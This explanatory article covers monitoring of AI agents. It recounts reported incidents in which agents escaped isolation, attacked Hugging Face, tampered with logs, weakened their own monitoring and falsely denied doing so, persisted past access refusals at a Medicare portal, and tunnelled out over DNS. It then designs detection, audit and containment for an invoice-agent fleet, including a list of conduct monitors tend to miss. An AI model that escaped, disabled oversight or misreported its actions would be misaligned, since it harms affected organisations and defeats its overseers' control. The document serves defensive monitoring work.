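The reviewing model relies partly on what an agent writes in its reasoning. When a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves the reward unchanged, to avoid teaching its models to hide their intent.

The model may still earn a reward for the conduct that set off the alarm. OpenAI has accepted this drawback to keep the reasoning informative, which seems reasonable as long as people use the alerts to correct the tasks that reward misconduct. But OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. If this continues, evidence from outside the transcript will matter more. In two cases in October, agents also weakened OpenAI's internal monitoring while carrying out other tasks, according to ABC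 News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

OpenAI offers a more limited version of the system to some outside customers. It can stop a conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but OpenAI's staff don't routinely review the flagged cases. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed, and that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. OpenAI's promises not to retain some customers' data can also limit how much of a session is available to the monitor. Customers therefore can't assume that the internal system's results will apply to their own agents.

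### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face attack

A monitor can prevent harm only if it raises an alert and someone responds before the agent does the damage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Most of the dates below come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which compiles them from a talk by OpenAI. The report of the June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

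| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 7 | OpenAI began training a new experimental model. |
| May 8 | An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave files on a shared internal server. |
| Following days | Another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and more agents began exchanging messages. |
| May 26 | Agents gained indirect internet access through the server. |
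| June 11 | OpenAI began training a second, "highly persistent" model with access to the same server. |
| June 26 | Agents exploited an unknown flaw that let them run commands on the server. |
| June 27 | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. |
| July 4 | The agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the flaw. |

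Agents found the first messages while browsing the server's list of files, and an employee could presumably have done the same. But a monitor that read one session at a time might not have flagged an agent for leaving a note asking for a missing file. The pattern was clear only across many sessions, just as a session's purpose can be clear only across many actions. In the current system, alignment reviewers compare reports from different cases, which gives them a better chance of noticing such a pattern.

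The June 27 alert came only a day after the agents became able to run commands on the server. But according to Axios, OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. A better detector would not have been enough if nobody followed up on its alerts.

The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. To measure the models' maximum hacking ability, OpenAI ran the evaluation without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity. It also deliberately left off the new deployment safeguards it had built for long-running models, and its misalignment monitors were not running in these evaluations.

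OpenAI turned off the blocking safeguards because blocking the models would have interfered with the measurement. That doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that only alerted staff would not have interfered, at least until someone decided to stop the run.

OpenAI discovered its responsibility through an exchange with Hugging Face, not through an alert. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because someone had used them in the attack. *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, by Shivam, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers over several days. If the attack took four days, the attackers averaged about 90 actions every half hour, so agents could do a lot even between a monitor's half-hourly reviews.

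### What the Hugging Face replay adds

OpenAI later ran its expanded monitors on the recorded behaviour from the attack. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, the agents didn't breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

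The result is encouraging because the monitors raised the alarm early, after the agents had escaped but before they had broken into Hugging Face. It is still much weaker evidence than a live detection, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying this attack and so knew what kind of conduct the monitors had to catch. Anthropic's quick filter had a similar advantage on the cases Anthropic had used to tune it. The next attack may involve conduct that nobody has thought to look for.

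A replay of one incident also barely constrains the miss rate. Catching one attack out of one is compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 percent, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's three incidents. Diario TI adds that the company did the reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

The replay also could not test how people would have responded. In July, an alert would have arrived among an ordinary week's false alarms, and staff had already failed to act on earlier warnings. Under the October paging policy, an alert from an evaluation, unlike one from a training run, could have waited until office hours. A weekend's delay would have used up the 30-hour margin unless the system had paused the agents automatically.

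A developer can still replay old incidents through every new version of a monitor to check that the update hasn't made it worse. But the developer needs other tests to learn about unfamiliar misconduct. OpenAI describes auditor agents that vary tasks and environments to search for new ways a model might misbehave, which also lets the company test whether its safeguards detect the misbehavior.

### September's live alert and the Medicare portal

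OpenAI's best evidence comes from a training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened containment.

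Unlike the replay, this alert did not depend on knowing what the model was about to do, and a real employee had to respond to it. The conditions were favourable, though. Frontier training is the only kind of work for which alerts can reach staff at any hour. The case was also fairly easy to judge, because a model in an isolated environment isn't supposed to reach the internet at all. An agent that uses the internet every day for its job would be harder to assess. The model was already online when the monitors detected this, so the alert could limit the damage but not prevent the escape. OpenAI still relies heavily on containment during training, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses first.

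The third incident went unnoticed for much longer. On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and the company learned of it only in August, at least six weeks later. Connections to outside websites normally appear in network logs, so comparing the logs with transcripts might have revealed the access much sooner, if the logs covered that environment. Late discovery also harms the organisation whose systems were accessed, because it can't investigate or close the route in until it learns of the access.

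The Medicare case is a reason not to treat September's 15-minute detection time as typical. Incidents that take months to detect are missing from a company's recent record, so the recent incidents it knows about are the ones it detected quickly. If agents had escaped in late September and OpenAI had taken as long to find out as it did with the Medicare portal, it would not have discovered the escape until November, after it had published its account of the new system.

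## A worked design for agents with no incidents

Suppose a company uses AI agents to handle invoices that don't match its orders. In each session, an agent reads one invoice, compares it with the order and the contract, emails the supplier about any difference and prepares a payment. The agents all run on the same newly released model and complete 20,000 sessions a day in total. None of them has caused an incident. For planning, the company assumes that 4 sessions a day are risky, or 1 in 5,000. This is a guess, so the design also needs a way to check it.

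No official standard explains how to build such a monitor. NIST, the American standards agency, held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on the subject. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners lacked trusted guidelines, settled thresholds and correctly labelled cases to test against. Some also didn't know what to do when a monitor found an anomaly.

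The closest thing to a checklist is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote it mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents, but say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, so they fall outside this definition. The invoice company should still count them as risky, because a payment to a fraudster costs the same whether or not a malicious email prompted it.

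### Writing down the authorised scope

Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University in Australia, told The Indian Express that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. He expects many companies to buy monitoring dashboards without writing that boundary down.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose sorting an agent's possible actions into three tiers. For the invoice agents, the tiers might look like this:

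| Authority | Actions |
|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | Read this supplier's invoice, order and contract; email the address on file; make a payment below the current limit |
| The agent proposes and a person approves | Make a larger payment; change a supplier's bank details; email a new address |
| The agent never does it | Create accounts; change permissions; alter logs or monitors; open another supplier's records |

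The policy also needs stop conditions. Arora and colleagues think the people who write the policy should decide when an agent keeps trying, and that leaving this decision out is a common source of runaway behaviour. An invoice agent might have to stop and ask for help after 40 minutes, after three failed attempts to open a document, or as soon as a system denies it access. The policy can restrict combinations of tools too. An agent may need to read bank details and to send emails, but after reading bank details it shouldn't email anyone outside the company until the message has been checked by a person or against a fixed rule.

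Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and illustrated the method with two examples, but they haven't yet tested it on working agents.

The company shouldn't rely on the agents to obey the policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the access its task requires and routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict list of permitted addresses. ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the term American agencies now use for AI.) If the gateway holds the credentials, an agent that tries to open another supplier's records will fail. The monitor is still necessary because somebody may set a permission wrongly, and because an agent can do harm with access it legitimately has.

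### Signals that need no history

Once the scope is written down, a simple program can look for four kinds of conduct from the first session. The daily counts in this table are invented.

| Signal | What the program looks for | A harmless cause | Harmless sessions flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new route after a refusal | The agent tries another tool, account or address after a system denies it access | The link was out of date | 600 |
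| A search for credentials | The agent looks for passwords or keys that its task doesn't require | The supplier locked an attachment with a password | 250 |
| Growing access | The agent uses more systems or records than the policy lists | The supplier has several subsidiaries | 700 |
| Interference with logs | The agent stops, edits or redirects a log, alert or monitor | The agent was clearing temporary files | 50 |

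If no session triggers two signals, the program flags 1,600 harmless sessions, or 8 percent.

Arora bases the refusal signal on the Medicare case in Australia, described in The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites*. An OpenAI agent collecting public figures on medical spending tried other routes after the statistics portal denied it access. Arora argues that most monitoring looks for large spikes in activity and should instead look for "persistence past a refusal". The program has to distinguish a refusal from a fault, though, because it is normal to try again after a server times out but not to try a colleague's account after the server replies that the agent lacks permission.

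The company can make the credentials signal more precise with canaries, which the agencies also recommend. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password in a folder that isn't needed to process any invoice. Since no legitimate task uses the password, a login attempt with it is very likely a true alarm.

An agent's access can also grow over months as people connect it to more systems one by one. Arora points out that no single change looks dramatic, yet the agent ends up doing far more than anyone approved. A learned baseline would shift as access grows, so the program should compare the agent's access with the signed policy instead.

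The logs are well worth watching because, according to Arora, roughly one in five agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their own activity records. The invoice company should therefore have the gateway write the logs to storage that the agents can't reach. The agents may also interfere for mundane reasons. In one of two October cases reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent suppressed security alerts because it had decided that an earlier instruction not to send Slack messages also applied to alerts. The program should flag interference regardless of the reason the agent gives.

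### Conduct that monitors tend to miss

Arora lists four kinds of conduct that current monitors are likely to miss: slow and persistent attempts, coordination between agents, changes to an agent's own logs, and the use of an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. Storing logs separately deals with changes to them, but the other three need additional checks.

The company may be able to see slow attempts only by comparing sessions. Suppose 30 sessions in one week each make a single request to the payroll server and stop when it refuses. Each agent has obeyed the policy, so the program flags none of them. But an invoice agent has no reason to contact payroll, and 30 such requests suggest a shared cause. The company should also count refusals by target over a week or more.

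The invoice company can also look for coordination by counting how many sessions write to the same unusual folder or contact the same new address. The Australian Government requires its agencies to monitor both individual agents and the system they form together. Even monitoring at both levels may not be enough if a supplier uses agents to answer its email. Arora warns that neither company can see the whole exchange when agents from two companies negotiate. The invoice company could require a person to approve any payment that an agent has renegotiated.

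Misuse of authorised tools is the hardest kind of conduct to describe in a rule. For example, the OpenAI model that escaped in September used the Domain Name System, which normally looks up internet addresses, to communicate with an outside chatbot. A language model that reads the whole session may detect this, but in this design it reads only sessions that the simple program has flagged. Such misuse is therefore the most likely to go unnoticed, and the company needs audits to find it.

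### Seeded tests and borrowed incidents

The company has no incidents of its own, but it can base test cases on other companies' incidents. An engineer takes the trace of a harmless invoice session and edits it so that a supplier's portal denies the agent access and the agent logs in with a different supplier's account. This reproduces the central feature of the Medicare case. The engineer also makes a harmless version, in which the agent is denied access in the same way but asks for help. If the monitor flags both, it may be reacting to the refusal or to signs of editing.

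Suppose the engineers build 30 versions of each of ten borrowed incidents, and the simple program misses 15 of the 300. Its miss rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 8 percent. But if all 15 misses are versions of the same incident, the program missed half the versions of that incident. The company should report results internally for each kind of incident and withhold some kinds from the people who tune the monitor.

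Where a test enters the system also matters. The Indian Express reports that METR studied monitors that review one action at a time and found that an action could fall outside the monitoring criteria, never reach the monitor, evade detection, or reach a person who wrongly cleared it. A test that begins at the gateway and ends with a person's decision covers all four failures. The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the monitor, but using AI only where its mistakes could not harm critical systems.

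If the company adds five seeded cases a day to the reviewers' queue, it can check 150 human decisions in a month. The seeds may also keep reviewers more alert, but they might then do worse on days without seeds, so the company should make the seeding permanent.

### Setting the thresholds

The simple program catches 95 percent of risky sessions and wrongly flags 8 percent of harmless ones, so each day it passes on 3.8 of the 4 risky sessions and about 1,600 harmless ones. A language model then reads these sessions in full, much like the slower stage of auto mode's classifier. If the model keeps 90 percent of the risky sessions and 5 percent of the harmless ones, people receive 3.4 risky sessions and 80 harmless ones, or about 83 in total. The other 0.6 risky sessions a day, about four a week, go undetected.

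Running the more compute-intensive model on only 8 percent of sessions saves a lot of computing. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the same approach for another set of classifiers and cut the extra computing they required from 23 percent to about 1 percent.

The company can set the simple program's threshold on the first day by running it silently and choosing the score that flags 8 percent of sessions. To set the reviewing model's threshold, the company needs to weigh the time spent reviewing false flags against the value of finding more risky sessions. The table shows three invented settings and assumes each case takes ten minutes to review.

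| Setting | True flags kept | False flags kept | Cases for people a day | Risky cases among them | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 percent | 1 percent | 19 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Middle | 90 percent | 5 percent | 83 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Lenient | 98 percent | 15 percent | 244 | 3.7 | 41 |

Moving from the strict to the middle setting adds about 84 false flags, or 14 hours of work, for each additional risky session found. Moving from the middle to the lenient setting adds about 526 false flags, or 88 hours, for each additional session. The middle setting makes sense if the company would spend two days of a person's time, but not two weeks, to stop one more risky session.

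A false flag takes up reviewers' time and also delays a harmless payment. At the middle setting, this happens in about 0.4 percent of sessions, so a supplier with 20 disputed invoices a month has about an 8 percent chance of at least one such delay that month. In practice, the delays would affect suppliers with unusual accounts more often, such as those with many subsidiaries, so the company should check whether the same suppliers keep triggering alarms.

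Only about 4 percent of the cases reviewers read are risky, so they may start clearing cases without much thought. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71 percent among staff in security operations centres, where many alerts are false. They recommend monitoring agents according to their risk. The company could use the lenient setting for sessions that involve a change of bank details and the strict one for sessions that only answer a supplier's question.

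### Clearing a flagged agent

When the reviewing model flags a session, the gateway should hold the agent's next consequential action until a person decides. For serious alarms, AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends saving the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then revoking its credentials. Revoking them matters because an agent that is only stopped can restart with the same permissions. The saved record matters because an AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, as participants at a NIST workshop noted in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

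The reviewer compares the gateway's log with the written policy and shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation. In the other October case, an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor while copying code and later incorrectly claimed that it had not. The reviewer can then reach one of three decisions:

- If the conduct was within scope, the reviewer releases the session and records a false flag.
- If the policy was unclear, the person responsible for it decides what it should permit and rewrites it before the session continues.
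- If the conduct was out of scope, an employee finishes the invoice, and investigators search every other session for the same conduct.

AWS recommends requiring more than one person to approve an agent's return after a serious case. Under the federal practices, the operator should first check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

A cleared agent should face the same scrutiny as before. The company shouldn't treat a confirmed violation as a defect in that agent alone, because all its agents are copies of the same model.

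### Auditing unflagged sessions

People never see about 19,917 of the day's sessions. To estimate how many of these are risky, the company has to read a random sample. If it reads a fraction $f$ of them for $T$ days and finds no risky session, the $3/n$ rule gives a 95 percent ceiling of

$$\text{missed sessions a day} \le \frac{3}{fT}.$$

A 1 percent audit for 30 days covers about 6,000 sessions and gives a ceiling of $3/(0.01 \times 30) = 10$ missed sessions a day. This ceiling is higher than the total of 4 risky sessions a day that the company assumed. Even if the monitor caught nothing, the audit would have a 30 percent chance of finding no misses.

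Reading 199 sessions also takes about 33 hours a day, more than twice as long as reviewing the alerts. The next table shows what other audits would achieve over 30 days. The last column assumes that the monitor misses 0.58 risky sessions a day, as designed.

| Audit | Sessions read a day | Ceiling if it finds no misses | Chance of finding at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 percent | 199 | 10 a day | 16 percent |
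| Random 5 percent | 996 | 2 a day | 58 percent |
| Random 10 percent | 1,992 | 1 a day | 82 percent |
| 200 sessions that the reviewing model cleared | 200 | 0.8 a day, among cleared sessions only | 78 percent |

The targeted audit in the last row takes about as much work as the 1 percent audit but is far more likely to find a miss. The reviewing model clears about 1,520 sessions a day, and these contain 0.38 of the 0.58 missed risky sessions. But this audit provides no evidence about the 18,400 sessions that the simple program never flagged, where a new kind of misconduct would probably be. The company therefore also needs some random auditing. OpenAI's 5 percent sample serves the same purpose.

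Auditors can also choose sessions by possible harm. If only 2,000 sessions a day involve large payments, reading 200 of them gives a ceiling of 1 missed session a day among those that could do the most harm.

Another language model could read 2,000 sessions a day, which is too many for employees. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, people would have about 20 more cases a day to check. If it detected 90 percent of risky sessions, the ceiling for a 10 percent audit would rise only from 1 to about 1.1 a day. The auditing model should preferably come from a different developer than the reviewing model, because two similar models may miss the same things.

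### Updating the estimate

The company can update its guess of 4 risky sessions a day as it confirms real cases. A simple formula is

$$\text{risky sessions a day} = \frac{a + x}{b + cT},$$

where $x$ is the number of confirmed cases in $T$ days and $c$ is the share of risky sessions that reach people. The starting guess is $a/b$, and $b$ is the number of days of evidence the guess is worth. With little reason to trust its guess, the company sets $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. According to the seeded tests, $c$ is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$. If reviewers confirm 60 cases in 30 days, the new estimate is $64/26.65$, or about 2.4 a day.

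This estimate depends on the seeded tests being realistic. If the monitor catches only half of the risky sessions, 60 confirmed cases imply that the original guess of 4 a day was right and that the monitor misses 2 a day. The number of alerts can't show which catch rate is correct, but a large enough audit can. If the monitor catches 85.5 percent of risky sessions, a 10 percent audit should find about one miss in 30 days. If it catches half, the audit should find about six, with only a 1 in 400 chance of finding none. A 1 percent audit would find none more than half the time in either case.

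### Pooling copies and resetting the count

The company can pool sessions from different copies if they use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and do similar work. It can then treat 2,000 such copies as one agent that works 20,000 sessions a day, and learn something within days. But the sessions aren't independent, because the copies share faults. If a badly configured supplier portal leads one copy into risky conduct, it will probably do the same to many others.

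Survey statisticians have a formula for observations that come in groups. If $n$ sessions fall into groups of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between sessions in the same group, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent sessions. Suppose the agents use 400 supplier portals, so that each portal has 50 sessions a day, and $r$ is 0.1. One day's 20,000 sessions are then worth about 3,400 independent ones. A month's 600,000 sessions are worth only about 4,000, because the agents keep visiting the same portals. More days add almost nothing, while new portals add a good deal.

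The same correction weakens the audit. The 6,000 sessions in the 1 percent audit include about 15 from each portal, so they provide only about as much information as 2,500 independent sessions. This raises the ceiling on missed sessions from 10 a day to about 24. The company can't know $r$ before the first failures, but it can get a rough idea by putting 50 copies of the agent in the same tempting situation and seeing whether nearly all misbehave or only a few.

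Because risky sessions are correlated, an average of 4 a day could also mean many quiet days and one disaster. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and this fleet would take 175 average days to produce that many risky sessions. If several flagged sessions involve the same target within an hour, the system should bypass the queue and alert someone immediately.

The company must restart its count of clean sessions whenever it changes the model, rewrites an instruction or adds a tool. Arora and colleagues say that after a model upgrade, engineers should retest the boundaries between tiers and the conditions for handing control to a person, as well as the agent's accuracy. If only the monitor changes, the agents' conduct stays the same, but the company must rerun the seeded tests and audits. It can measure the new false positive rate in a day, since a day's 20,000 sessions are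 enough to estimate an 8 percent rate to within about 0.4 percentage points.

The old estimate can still serve as a guess. If the company gives it 5 percent of its former weight, $a$ falls from 64 to 3.2 and $b$ from 26.65 to about 1.3. The estimate remains 2.4 a day, but a few days of new evidence can change it substantially. Reusing old data this way is reasonable for estimating the workload, but the company shouldn't use old sessions to lower the ceiling on misses for a new model.

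### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Some conduct may be so rare that it doesn't occur in any test the company can afford. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to predict it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They estimated the probability $p$ that each test query would produce a bad response, even if that query had not yet produced one. They then looked at how the highest $p$ increased as they added queries.

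Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method converts each probability to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of $n$. This is equivalent to assuming that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the data determine $C$ and $k$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company tests 1,000 invoice tasks. One task in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing misconduct, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The value of $-\ln Q$ has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of a day's 20,000 tasks should have about a 7 percent chance of producing misconduct. The riskiest of a month's 600,000 should have about a 22 percent chance.

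In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, including some with only 100 queries, forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of forecasts, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

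They also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, using up to 100,000 standing instructions. When no instruction in the small test had raised the probability of choosing the bad action above 50%, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average.

Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can show that a behaviour missing from the tests is likely to appear in use. The method is harder to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues could often calculate a probability without generating many responses, whereas an invoice company might have to run a task 1,000 times to measure a 0.1 percent chance. The company could save work by restarting a session just after a refusal and sampling only the next few actions. The study also assumed that real queries resemble the test queries, which won't be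 true if the agents start doing new work or an attacker adapts. Jones and colleagues suggest using the method for live monitoring, where it could draw on recent queries, but they haven't tested this.

### Widening access in steps

The company should give its agents little access at first, as United Nations University recommends for institutions that adopt agents. For example, it might start with 1,000 sessions a day and let the agents only draft payments. If a 10 percent audit finds no misses in 30 days, the ceiling is 1 missed session a day. At the same rate, the full workload of 20,000 sessions a day could include up to 20 misses. The company might therefore move to 5,000 sessions a day and audit again before running the whole fleet.

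The operator can use the ceiling on misses to set the payment limit. Suppose it is willing to lose $5,000 a day in the worst plausible case. A ceiling of 10 missed sessions a day would then mean a limit of $500 per session, and the corrected ceiling of 24 would lower the limit to about $200. If a larger audit reduced the ceiling to 1, the limit could be $5,000. The limit has to apply to the total paid in a session, since an agent could otherwise split a large payment into small ones.

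A limit for each session doesn't protect against many copies failing together. If 700 agents each made a wrong payment of $500, the company would lose $350,000. The gateway therefore also needs a limit on what the whole fleet can pay to new accounts in an hour. A payment limit can't contain a leak of bank details, so the agents should still need approval before sending such data outside the company, no matter how long they have gone without an incident.

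Under the federal practices, senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a deployment starts or resumes. For the invoice fleet, they would review the seeded tests, the audit ceiling and the number of new portals at each step. If an audit finds a serious miss, the company should return to the previous limit until it knows how the session got through. A new model should start again at 1,000 sessions a day without permission to pay, while the old version handles the rest.
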